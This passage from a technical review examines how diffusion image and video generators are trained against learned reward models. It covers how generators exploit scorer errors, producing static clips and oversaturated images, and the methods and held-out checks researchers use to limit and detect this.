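The generator had learned to make nearly static videos. Subject consistency rose only because an object that doesn't move looks the same in every frame. The generated latents also became more alike in the scorer's features, and their scores diverged from those of real videos. In a separate comparison, the frozen reward left dynamic degree at about 67 after 500 updates but lowered imaging quality to 60.0. The kind of damage therefore seems to vary, and the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

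Su and colleagues give three reasons why latents are easy to exploit:

- Latents are continuous, so tiny changes to individual channels can raise the score. Text changes only in whole tokens.
- No decoder stands between the generator's output and the reward.
- The gradient has a short path, through a single denoising step. If the scorer shares its backbone with the generator, training can also change the very features that the head uses.

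The missing decoder and the shared backbone are more specific to latent rewards than the other two reasons. Continuity distinguishes latents from text but not from pixels, and ReFL and DRaFT-1 also have a short path because they differentiate through one step. PRFL and DiNa-LRM keep the scorer's weights separate from the generator's, which should make them somewhat harder to exploit. Su and colleagues show that latent rewards can fail very fast, but not how much faster they fail than rewards on decoded frames, because they didn't run the same test on both. The failure is also easy to miss during training, because nobody decodes the noisy latents that the reward scores.

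### Refitting the reward as the generator changes

CoRe, their proposed remedy, keeps updating the reward on what the generator currently makes. For each generator update, the reward head gets ten updates of its own, each with a fresh generated latent $g$, a preferred real video $x^+$ and a less preferred real video $x^-$. All three have the same noise level. With $\ell$ for the head's raw score, the loss is

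$$\log\big(1+e^{\ell(g)-\ell(x^+)}\big) + 0.5\,\log\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big).$$

The first term trains the head to score the good real video above the generated one. On its own, this term could turn the head into a detector of generated videos. The second term trains it to also distinguish good real videos from poor ones.

The generator's reward loss is $\max(0,\ \ell(x^+)-\ell(g))$, which is zero when the generated latent scores at least as high as the real video for the same prompt. This happened in 44 percent of generator updates. Another term pulls the generated latent's features towards those of the real video, and ordinary training on real videos continues.

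Refitting the reward wasn't enough on its own. When the generator had to reach a fixed high score, dynamic degree rose to 89.7 and then fell to 19.4 by update 750, even though refitting continued. After another 100 updates from a shared starting point, dynamic degree was 56.9 with the fixed target and 69.4 with the relative target. Pulling the features together raised it to at least 81.9, apparently because the generator copied camera and object motion from the real videos. Much of CoRe's benefit therefore comes from limiting how far the generator can raise the reward and from imitating good examples.

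CoRe raised the total VBench score from 83.96 to 84.92 and the VBench-2.0 score from 56.3 to 58.0. Training took about two hours on four H100 GPUs. But subject consistency fell from 96.4 to 92.9, and imaging quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4, almost as low as in the run with a frozen reward and an anchor. The experiments cover one small generator and rely on automatic scores, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the videos.

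### One latent space, and flaws that only pixels show

Each VAE encodes images differently, so a latent reward works only for generators that share its VAE. Liu and colleagues used the DiNa-LRM trained on SD3.5-M to improve the larger SD3.5-L, which shares its latent space, and PickScore rose along with the reward. DeFlowCritic also transferred to SD3.5-L, where it raised GenEval2 from 19.1 to 25.8. Khan and colleagues had to train a new critic for FLUX.1-dev. This took only about five GPU-hours with their small dataset, but training a model like DiNa-LRM takes hundreds of thousands of comparisons for every new latent space. HPSv3 scores images instead of latents, so it works with any generator.

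A latent reward is also computed without the pixels that people look at. Liu and colleagues warn that it may underweight small flaws that appear after decoding, and that optimisation can then amplify them. DiNa-LRM probably makes this worse by mixing 40 percent noise into the latent before scoring it, which can hide fine texture. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a lightweight penalty on the decoded picture, which would catch some of the flaws but put the decoder back into the backward pass.

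## Which rewards are used for video?

Researchers first trained video generators with image rewards such as HPS, applied to a few frames of each clip. Later they added rewards computed from the whole clip: models that match videos with text, scorers trained on people's judgments of videos, and latent reward models. Whole-clip rewards can take motion into account, but some have still made videos more static.

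### Image rewards on sampled frames

The simplest video reward is the average of an image reward $r$ over the frames $x_1,\dots,x_N$:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r(x_k,c), \qquad \nabla_{x_k} R = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{x_k} r(x_k,c).$$

When a reward model scores each frame separately, the gradient for each frame depends on that frame alone. Shuffling the frames doesn't change the score, so a video of a dog running can get the same reward as one in which the dog jumps about at random.

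Suppose four frames of a running dog score 0.26, 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25, for an average reward of 0.27. A frozen clip that repeats the second frame scores 0.30. An average can't be higher than the largest value in it, so no moving clip can score higher than a still of its own best frame. Training doesn't necessarily produce frozen clips, because each frame's score can also improve while the dog keeps running.

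In *InstructVideo*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied HPSv2 to ModelScopeT2V, an open generator that made 16-frame clips. Scoring the frames densely made the motion less continuous, so they divided each clip into four segments and scored one random frame from each. A plain average of the four scores still led to twitching shapes and jittering colours. They therefore multiplied the score of frame $g$ by $e^{-|g-8|}$, which favours the middle of the clip.

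This weighting is very steep, with a weight of 1 for frame 8, 0.37 for frame 7 and 0.0003 for frame 0. On average, the two middle segments carry about 98 percent of the total weight, so the outer frames change mainly because the generator uses the same parameters for every frame. A frozen clip would still get the highest possible score, but the reward has much less influence on most frames.

To save computation, Yuan and colleagues started from real videos mixed with noise and ran only the last 12 of 20 sampling steps. They backpropagated through only the final step and updated only LoRA weights, about 0.1 percent of the total. Two raters compared videos for 100 prompts and preferred the quality of the trained model's videos in 75.5 percent of cases and the original model's in 9 percent. The raters considered smoothness as part of quality, but nobody measured how much the videos moved.

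*Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) introduced VADER, which decodes only a random subset of frames. It also limits the backward pass to one sampling step and uses LoRA, gradient checkpointing and 16-bit arithmetic. The code can run on one GPU with 16 GB of memory, although the experiments used two with 48 GB each and took 12 hours on average.

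Frames are harder to decode separately in newer generators. HunyuanVideo's VAE, for example, compresses video fourfold along time, so decoding one frame generally means also decoding some of its neighbours.

With HPSv2 as the reward, people preferred VADER's videos to ModelScopeT2V's for quality in 79 percent of 100 responses and for matching the prompt in 61 percent. Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding each frame separately could make all the frames identical. They didn't see this happen and think the generator's original training prevented it. But they didn't measure motion, so some could have been lost without their noticing.

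### Measuring motion after training

Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *T2V-Turbo*, tested frame rewards and whole-clip rewards separately. They trained a student generator to imitate a slower teacher by turning a noisy latent into a finished video in one step. Since this training already produces one-step videos, they decoded those videos and added rewards to the loss. The reward gradient passes through only one call to the generator.

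The frame reward was HPSv2.1, applied to six random frames. The whole-clip reward was a video-text model, which measures how well a clip matches a caption, much as CLIP does for pictures. The video-text models learned from videos and their captions, not from people's preferences. In May 2024, Li and colleagues knew of no publicly released video scorer trained on preferences.

The table gives results for students of two teachers. Each student samples in four steps. Dynamic degree is the percentage of videos with substantial motion.

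| Teacher | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScopeT2V | None | 46.1 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| ModelScopeT2V | HPSv2.1 on frames | 38.3 | 68.9 | 70.3 |
| ModelScopeT2V | Video-text model | 55.0 | 56.4 | 71.4 |
| ModelScopeT2V | Both | 66.4 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| VideoCrafter2 | None | 42.5 | 52.7 | 55.7 |
| VideoCrafter2 | HPSv2.1 on frames | 47.5 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
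| VideoCrafter2 | Video-text model | 25.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| VideoCrafter2 | Both | 49.2 | 72.5 | 74.8 |

With ModelScopeT2V, the frame reward reduced motion and the video-text reward increased it. With VideoCrafter2, the effects were reversed, and the video-text reward cut the number of moving videos by about two fifths. The two students were trained with different video-text models (ViCLIP for ModelScopeT2V and InternVideo2 for VideoCrafter2), so either the reward or the generator could explain the reversal. Either way, a reward that takes the whole clip as input can still reduce motion, perhaps because a still picture of a dog on a beach matches "a dog running on a beach" quite well.

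Using both rewards gave the most motion for both students. However, the original ModelScopeT2V also has a dynamic degree of 66.4, so the rewards only restored the motion its student had lost by learning to sample in fewer steps.

Human raters compared videos for 700 prompts and preferred the four-step students trained with both rewards to their 50-step teachers. They answered questions about visual appeal, match to the prompt and overall preference, but none specifically about motion.

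Smoothness scores can stay high when a video loses motion, because a still clip is perfectly smooth. Gen-2, a commercial generator, scored 99.6 for motion smoothness but only 18.9 for dynamic degree. The ModelScopeT2V student's smoothness fell from 98.0 to 95.6 when the two rewards raised its dynamic degree by 20 points. Developers who check only smoothness and consistency between frames could therefore mistake a loss of motion for an improvement.

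Evidence from the newer Wan2.1 generators also doesn't suggest that only frame rewards reduce motion. In the PRFL experiments, training with PickScore on the first frame reduced motion on VBench no more than training on real videos without a reward did. Su and colleagues tested a frozen latent reward that scored whole clips, and it made videos nearly static.

### Adding motion from real videos

In *T2V-Turbo-v2*, Li, Long and colleagues (2024) got much more motion without changing the reward. They used temporal attention, which describes how strongly each frame draws on the others at a given place in the picture. For every training video, they added noise to the real clip and recorded its temporal attention. During the first half of sampling, they then adjusted the teacher's latent to make its attention patterns more like the real clip's. The student learned to imitate this adjusted teacher,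 so it needs no reference video after training.

Dynamic degree rose from 61.4 to 90.0, while smoothness stayed at about 97 and the prompt-matching score fell from 78.3 to 77.1. Both versions used the same three rewards, with HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity computed on two random frames and InternVideo2 on the clip. Good examples therefore increased dynamic degree about as much as the best change of reward in the first T2V-Turbo, where adding the video-text reward to HPSv2.1 raised the ModelScopeT2V student's score by 28 points.

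The choice of rewards also affected the total VBench score. With motion guidance, the student scored 79.0 without any reward, 79.1 with HPSv2.1 alone, 81.4 with InternVideo2 alone and 83.5 with all three rewards. HPSv2.1 had helped a lot in the first T2V-Turbo, so how much it helps seems to depend on the training data.

Long captions may be part of the reason. HPSv2.1 and CLIP accept at most 77 tokens of text, and InternVideo2 accepts 40. The rewards raised the total score by 5.2 points on a dataset with short captions and by 2.5 points on one with long, detailed captions. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the token limits. But the long-caption model also started from a higher score, so it may have had less room to improve. They eventually applied the rewards only to videos with short captions.

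### Classifiers and video predictors

Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried two rewards that score the whole clip and need no captions or preference data. One was the probability that VideoMAE, a network fine-tuned to classify actions, gave to the action in the prompt. Their method raised the average probability from 0.14 to 0.79, while DDPO, a policy-gradient method, reached 0.21.

One example suggests that some of this gain came from changes in appearance. VideoMAE often classified the original videos for "a person eating donuts" as baking cookies. After training, the face was easier to see and the doughnuts had bright colours and sprinkles, which made them harder to confuse with cookies. The reward can therefore rise without any improvement in how the person eats.

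The other reward is the negative of the prediction error of V-JEPA, a network trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video from the rest. Prabhudesai and colleagues used it on Stable Video Diffusion, which turns a picture into a short clip. To make clips three times as long, they fed the last frame back in as the next starting picture, but errors built up and objects such as a teddy bear lost their shape. In their examples, training with the V-JEPA reward fixed much of this.

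The paper gives no measurements for this experiment. The reward's obvious weakness is that a frozen clip should be very easy to predict, and so should score well. V-JEPA looks useful against objects that warp or vanish, but a developer would probably need to combine it with something that encourages motion.

### Scorers trained on human judgments of video

VideoScore, released in 2024, was one of the first open scorers trained on people's ratings of generated videos. Its developers presented it as an automatic metric. Su and colleagues explain that VisionReward covers both images and videos and breaks preferences down into interpretable dimensions.

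VideoAlign, from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the text. Developers can therefore choose how much each one counts, which they can't do with a single preference score. For example, if one clip scores 2 for visual quality and 0 for motion quality, and another scores 1 for both, their totals are equal, but doubling the weight of motion quality makes the second clip win by 3 to 2. Even a high weight on motion quality may not prevent static videos, because motion quality is different from the amount of motion.

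VideoAlign agreed with 78.8 percent of human labels in the PRFL test, which covered motion and body shape. Backpropagating through it also slightly raised the generator's VBench-2.0 score in the Diffusion-DRF experiments, while backpropagating through PickScore lowered the score. This comparison is better evidence for a dedicated video scorer than the older T2V-Turbo results, although VideoAlign's benefit declined with longer training.

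Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LatSearch*, trained a latent reward model for the same three dimensions. People or an existing scorer can judge only the finished video, so Zhao and colleagues had to invent target scores for the noisy latents. They multiplied the finished video's scores $r$ by a measure of how similar the noisy latent $z_t$ was to the finished one:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{1+\cos(z_t,z_0)}{2}\; r.$$

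If a finished video scores 2 for motion and a noisy latent has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with it, the latent's target motion score is 1.4. All three scores shrink by the same factor, even though motion and fine detail may form at different stages of sampling.

LatSearch uses these scores to choose between several unfinished videos and doesn't need their gradient. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to be kept, and eventually only the one with the highest total remains. LatSearch outperformed ordinary Wan2.1 sampling on VBench-2.0. Compared with other search methods, it gave similar or better quality in up to 79 percent less time.

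### Steering the sampler with a reward gradient

Policy-gradient methods such as Flow-GRPO add random noise during sampling and learn from the videos that happen to score well. *Euphonium* (Zhong, Lian et al., 2026) uses a reward gradient to make good videos more likely to be sampled.

One latent reward model consists of eight transformer blocks from HunyuanVideo and a small output network. Its training data came from 200,000 videos, generated from 20,000 prompts, that annotators had labelled good or bad for visual quality and motion. The model learned to score good videos above bad ones at any noise level, and it ranked more than 70 percent of pairs correctly at every level tested.

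During training, each sampling step becomes

$$z_{i-1} = \mathrm{step}(z_i) + h_i\,\lambda\,\nabla_{z_i} r(z_i,t_i,c),$$

where $\mathrm{step}$ is the ordinary noisy sampling step, $h_i$ is its length and $\lambda=0.1$. This reward gradient is taken with respect to the noisy latent. It passes through the small reward model but not through the generator or the decoder, so it adds only 2.4 percent to the time per step and 8.5 percent to peak memory.

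A policy-gradient update trains the generator on the steered videos. For each prompt, the method makes eight videos and compares their scores. It uses the latent reward at each step and a second reward, from a VLM with 1 billion weights, for the finished, decoded video. The update makes the steps of above-average videos more probable, and it calculates these probabilities as if there had been no steering.

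Suppose an ordinary step would move one latent value to 0.80 on average, but the reward gradient adds 0.02 and random noise adds 0.01, so the value becomes 0.83. If the video scores above average, the update moves the generator's own prediction from 0.80 towards 0.83, which includes the push from the reward. If the video scores below average, the update moves the prediction away from 0.83. A push that was identical in all eight videos would roughly cancel out, so the generator should mainly learn the pushes that go with better scores. It can then run without the reward model.

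Zhong and colleagues compared total VBench-2.0 scores after training HunyuanVideo in different ways:

| Training | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 51.09 |
| Flow-GRPO | 51.52 |
| DanceGRPO | 51.85 |
| Euphonium without steering | 53.61 |
| Euphonium without the decoded-video reward | 53.59 |
| Euphonium without latent scores in the update | 53.95 |
| Full Euphonium | 54.24 |

Steering accounts for 0.63 of the 3.15 points gained, which suggests that combining two rewards matters more. The decoded-video reward contributes about as much as steering, perhaps because it covers fine details that the latent reward misses. Euphonium also reached its highest reward 1.66 times as fast as DanceGRPO.

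Steering can harm motion if it starts too early. Applying it throughout sampling gave a score of 53.64, hardly better than no steering, and caused abrupt jumps between frames. Zhong and colleagues think it disturbed the generator while the structure and motion were still forming. Limiting it to the second half of sampling raised the score to 54.24, while making it ten times stronger lowered the score to 52.86. Zhong and colleagues did not report dynamic degree, so these results don't show whether the videos moved more or less.

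Another option is to steer with the gradient of a reward on decoded video, but backpropagating through the decoder needs too much memory. Estimating the gradient from two slightly altered latents avoids the backward pass, but when this was tried, the videos collapsed into blocks of noise.

### Rewards for open video models in 2026

Recent experiments on open video generators mostly use Wan2.1 or HunyuanVideo. The projects below all come from 2026, and none relies on an image reward applied frame by frame:

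| Project | Generator | Reward | How the project uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DRF | Wan2.1-1.3B | VLM answers about 10 decoded frames | Gradient trains the generator |
| Euphonium | HunyuanVideo | Latent reward model and a VLM on decoded video | Latent gradient steers sampling; both scores train the generator |
| LatSearch | Wan2.1 | Latent reward model with three scores | Scores select among candidates |
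| CoRe | Wan2.1-1.3B | Latent reward model, refitted during training | Gradient trains the generator |
| GenRM-Flow | Wan2.1 | Comparison of two copies of the generator | Scores train the generator |

These researchers started from released weights, so the rewards they chose may differ from those the companies behind Wan2.1 and HunyuanVideo use in their own training. Latent rewards are popular largely because they save the memory the decoder would use.

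## Why does a rising score stop meaning better images?

A rising score stops meaning better images once the generator starts to exploit the reward model's errors. With some errors, a tiny change to the pixels raises the score a lot without improving the image. Others come from a real preference in the training data, such as one for vivid colours, which the reward model keeps rewarding beyond the point where people would want more. Smoothing the reward model can help with the first kind of error, but it doesn't remove a learned bias.

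### Steep mistakes

Image classifiers have the same weakness. An adversarial example is a picture with small, often invisible changes that make a classifier name the wrong object. An attacker can find these changes by following the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels, just as direct reward optimisation follows the gradient of the reward.

The number of pixels helps to explain why this works so well. Suppose all 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 picture affect the score equally strongly, some upwards and some downwards, and each value changes by the same small amount. If the changes go in random directions, most of their effects cancel, and the total is typically about 887 (the square root of 786,432) times the effect of one value. If every change follows the sign of the gradient, all 786,432 effects add up. A scorer can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still be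 very sensitive to a change along its gradient.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking works much like an adversarial attack. They measure how sharp a reward $r$ is around the generated pictures $x$:

$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big] \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[r(x) - r\Big(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\Big)\right].$$

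This is the largest drop in score within a distance $\rho$ of the picture. Searching the whole neighbourhood would take too long, so the approximation uses one step of length $\rho$ against the pixel gradient. For a very small $\rho$, the drop is $\rho$ times the gradient's length.

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K and tracked the reward's sharpness during training. They used PickScore and ImageReward as stand-ins for human judgments of the images. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so the images tended to score worse on both when the reward was sharper. This fits their theory, but it isn't strong evidence that sharpness causes the decline, because any two quantities that trend steadily during training will correlate.

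### Flattening the reward

Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the reward with the lowest score in the neighbourhood:

$$\tilde r(x,c) = \min_{d(x,x')<\rho} r(x',c),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance between pictures. Imagine a scorer that gives 0.30 across a broad range of good pictures and 0.35 on a narrow spike, with scores of 0.25 just beside the spike. Ordinary training is drawn to the spike. The flattened reward is 0.30 for the good pictures and 0.25 for the spike, so training has no reason to go there.

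RSA-FT flattens the reward with respect to the pixels and also with respect to the generator's weights. The second idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also perform well. One update goes as follows:

1. Generate a picture and compute the reward gradient with respect to its pixels and with respect to the weights.
2. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and generate the picture again from the same noise.
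3. Shift the new picture's pixels slightly against the pixel gradient from step 1.
4. Score the result, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and apply it to the original, unshifted weights.

The method leaves the reward model unchanged, so it is easy to add to existing training code. Kim and Sim set both shifts to a length of 0.01. Taken literally, a shift of that length spread over a picture's 786,432 values moves each one by about 0.00001, hundreds of times less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The pixel part of RSA-FT can therefore smooth out only extremely local steepness, and it is a little surprising that it has much effect.

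They added RSA-FT to four direct methods, with HPSv2 as the training reward. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts, with HPSv2.1 scores multiplied by 100:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.35 | 0.032 |
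| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| DRTune with RSA-FT | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.903 |

(The paper's tables disagree on a few figures. One gives DRTune with RSA-FT an ImageReward score of 1.452, but the text and another table give 0.903.)

AlignProp gained by far the most from RSA-FT. It was also the clearest case of hacking in the table, since it was the only method whose PickScore had fallen below the original generator's. ReFL and DRTune had already raised both held-out scores well above the original's, which suggests that RSA-FT had little hacking to repair. RSA-FT also raised HPSv2.1 in all four cases. That score would probably have fallen if RSA-FT only stopped the generator from exploiting HPSv2, so part of the benefit may just be better optimisation.

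Pixel shifts and weight shifts each helped the first three methods on their own, but with DRTune, either one alone lowered PickScore slightly, from 21.91 to 21.83. The gains on newer generators are small. On FLUX.1-dev, RSA-FT raised DRTune's PickScore from 22.59 to 22.67. By PickScore's formula, that means people would prefer the new picture 52 percent of the time. A study with 17 annotators supports the method, but Kim and Sim say the study is too small to be conclusive.

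### A bias that flattening keeps

Suppose now that the scorer has learned that people like vivid colours, and that its score rises steadily with saturation. There is no spike to remove. The simplest case is a linear reward, $r(x) = a\cdot x + b$, for which the flattened version is

$$\tilde r(x) = a\cdot x + b - \rho\,\|a\| .$$

Flattening subtracts the same amount from every picture. The gradient is still $a$, so training pushes towards saturated colours exactly as before.

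Such a bias can arise even when the training data is accurate. People may choose the more colourful of two ordinary pictures most of the time. The scorer learns this preference correctly, but it was trained on few pictures so colourful that people reject them. Wu and colleagues asked HPSv2's annotators to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" as well as the prompt, which would allow such a preference to affect their choices.

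Clark and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 generally made images more colourful and less photorealistic. When they trained on a mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor, the generator sometimes drew detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. More detail probably helps with most prompts, so this looks like a sensible preference applied too widely. Nobody has traced these changes to particular human choices, but a broad bias explains a style that appears across many prompts more easily than many unrelated spikes in the reward would.

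### A predicted preference of 99.98 percent

The scorer's own formula can reveal when training has gone beyond its evidence. In the DRaFT experiments of 2023, training on HPSv2 raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's average from 0.2695 to 0.3536. These are cosines, and HPSv2 turns a difference between two cosines into a predicted preference with

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k\,(0.3536-0.2695)}},$$

where $k$ is CLIP's learned scaling factor, the inverse of the temperature. If $k$ is 100, the most that CLIP allows, the exponent is 8.41 and $P$ is 99.98 percent. In other words, only about one person in 4,500 would prefer the original generator's picture. (This treats the gain as equal for every prompt.)

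Wu and colleagues say the temperature is learned but don't give its value, so the factor of 100 needs checking. Any factor above 82 puts the prediction over 99.9 percent, while a factor of 50 would give 98.5 percent. Their annotator data allow a rough check. GLIDE, the weakest generator in their benchmark, has an average score of 0.2355, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 has 0.2717. Annotators agreed with each other on 93.1 percent of the comparisons between these two. If the chance $p$ of preferring Stable Diffusion is the same in every comparison, then $p^2+(1-p)^2 = 0.931$ and $p$ is 96.4 percent. HPSv2 would predict this preference with a factor of about 91. The same calculation for GLIDE and CogView2 gives a factor of about 97. A factor close to 100 therefore fits the votes, and for the DRaFT gain, even a factor of 91 predicts a preference of 99.95 percent.

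Human choices are never as one-sided as one vote in 4,500. The highest agreement between annotators for any two generators in the test set was 93.1 percent, and one of those generators was very weak. Even if people generally preferred the new pictures, mistakes and unusual tastes would give the old ones more than one vote in 4,500.

HPSv2's training also did little to make such large gaps accurate. Once a pair's scaled gap reaches 4 in the correct direction, the loss is only 0.018, so widening the gap to 8.41 reduces the loss by less than 0.018. The score in this region extrapolates from much smaller differences.

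A prediction of 99.98 percent shows that the scorer's output isn't based on good evidence about the pictures, but it doesn't prove that they got worse. In this case there are signs that they did. Clark and colleagues also published unselected pictures from DRaFT-1, a slightly less optimised generator that averages 0.3467, and describe it as overfitted to HPSv2, with less variety and less photorealism. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) likewise links reward hacking to objectives that maximise a reward without limit.

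### Two runs without the reward gradient

Some of the best-documented cases of reward hacking come from policy-gradient training. In January 2026, Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, for about 3,000 steps with different rewards: HPS, an object detector, HPS and the detector together, and a VLM that judged whether the picture matched the prompt.

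Each reward mostly improved the scores that resembled it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and prompt matching, and the metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the VLM raised the object and prompt-matching scores but lowered HPS and the aesthetic score, and the pictures became simple scenes built around the requested objects. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run.

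None of the rewards stopped the generators from producing distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. On the 202 image pairs that had exposed this weakness in HPS, ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 133 and tied in 7. The aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher in 118, which is worse than guessing.

Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade pictures for the WISE benchmark, whose prompts require some world knowledge:

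| Generator | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Janus-Pro-1B trained on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Janus-Pro-7B trained on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |

The same reward improved the small generator on every measure but made the large one less realistic. This may be because the small generator had many obvious faults that HPS could help correct, while the large one had fewer and so had less to gain before training began to exploit HPS's mistakes. Adding a reward for pictures without artifacts raised the large generator's realism to 0.661.

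*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO. The reward kept rising, but at about step 160 the images collapsed into severe oversaturation. With UnifiedReward instead, the images slowly became unnaturally dark, so the way they degrade depends on the reward.

One explanation is that GRPO normalizes scores within each group of images, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. Four images with scores of 0.2800, 0.2802, 0.2804 and 0.2806 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The advantages would be the same if the gaps were a hundred times larger. Meaningless differences between nearly identical scores can therefore influence training as strongly as real ones.

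Pref-GRPO has a VLM compare the pictures in pairs and uses each picture's win rate as its reward. This avoided the collapse and raised the score on UniGenBench, a test of prompt following, from 61.3 to 69.5. As a control, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates, and the pictures drifted towards darkness much less.

The small gaps may not explain this result, because ranking eight almost equal pictures still gives the best one a full share of wins and the worst one none. But converting scores to shares of wins also limits outliers, which may matter as much as the small gaps. In a group of eight, a single picture with an extreme score can get an advantage of 2.6 from raw scores but only 1.5 from shares of wins.

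### What carries over to direct methods

The biases and blind spots carry over to direct methods because they belong to the scorer. If HPSv2 gives a higher score to an oversaturated picture or a distorted racket, its gradient can push the generator toward such images too. Direct methods don't use GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, since they don't compare pictures in groups.

A scorer's steep mistakes probably matter more when training uses its gradient directly. *ReDiF* (2025), which trains few-step generators, argues that direct backpropagation follows the scorer's gradient exactly for every image, while a policy-gradient method follows it only on average. The random noise in the policy-gradient method's sampling smooths the score, and the method also limits the size of each update. RSA-FT tries to achieve a similar smoothing.

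There seems to be no controlled comparison of how fast the two approaches hack the same reward. ReDiF compares them with the same reward, starting weights and budget, but its direct method also uses a sampler without added noise and a shortened backward pass, so any difference could come from those changes.

Direct methods can raise a reward in far fewer updates than other methods, so they should reach the scorer's mistakes earlier even if they do no more harm for each point gained. Comparing pictures at equal reward is therefore a fairer test of whether direct methods do more damage. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a penalty for moving away from the original generator slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards.

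### How to detect reward hacking

The usual check is to score the pictures with a second reward that training didn't use. If the training reward rises while the held-out reward falls, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the pictures may still be getting worse, as the HPSv2 run by Wang and colleagues shows:

| Score | Original FLUX.1-dev | After training on HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
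| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.04 | 3.09 |
| UniGenBench | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| GenEval | 62.9 | 59.3 |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.2 | 46.8 |

The trained generator got higher scores from all four learned scorers, although its pictures tended to be oversaturated. Its scores fell on all three benchmarks that test specific parts of the prompt.

To see why the learned scorers can fail together, write the training reward and the held-out reward as

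$$r_1 = q + b + e_1, \qquad r_2 = q + b + e_2,$$

where $q$ is the quality people care about, $b$ is a bias that both scorers share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their separate errors. Training on $r_1$ pushes up all three of its parts. If $b$ rises by 0.5 while $q$ falls by 0.3, the held-out score still goes up by 0.2. A held-out scorer can only expose the errors that it doesn't share.

PickScore and HPSv2 are likely to share many errors, because both are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model, OpenCLIP-H. Both scores may fail to reflect details that this model represents poorly. Using a different network doesn't solve the problem if the training data came from similar pictures and raters with similar tastes. For example, ImageReward uses BLIP, but it also learned from people's choices between Stable Diffusion pictures.

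This also weakens the evidence for RSA-FT. Kim and Sim used PickScore and ImageReward to show that sharpness is associated with worse images and that flattening improves them. If those two scorers share a bias with HPSv2, neither result would reveal it.

Held-out scorers can still help measure how much of a gain is specific to one reward. When Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT-1, the HPSv2 score rose by 0.077, compared with only 0.018 when they trained on PickScore instead. Most of the larger gain must therefore come from things that PickScore doesn't reward as much, even though both scorers use the same CLIP model.

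A check is more useful when it works differently from the reward. For example, GenEval's object detector and a preference model are each a reasonable check on training with the other. *Explicit Critic Guidance* reports that training on GenEval alone often gave simplified pictures with missing backgrounds, so a high GenEval score means much less once it has become the target. VLM judges make mistakes too. UniGenBench's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human majority on 83 percent of 400 questions about whether a picture met a specific requirement.

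Diversity can be measured without judging quality. A developer can generate many pictures for one prompt from different noise and track how similar they are. A sharp rise in similarity would reveal the kind of collapse that aesthetic training produced in 2023. This check would miss a generator that makes varied but oversaturated pictures. Tracking average saturation and brightness takes little computation and would probably have caught both drifts that Wang and colleagues found.

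Another option is to measure how much the pictures differ from the original generator's. Kim and Sim did this with FID, which compares two sets of pictures using features from an image network. RSA-FT reduced the distance from 76.4 to 48.7 with ReFL but increased it from 88.8 to 92.9 with DRTune. A large distance is a reason to look at the pictures, but real improvements also increase it.

People have to compare pictures because all the other checks depend on someone's guess about what could go wrong. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), the paper's method and Flow-GRPO reached similar benchmark scores when both were trained with PickScore, but the paper's method won 70 percent of direct comparisons for image quality.

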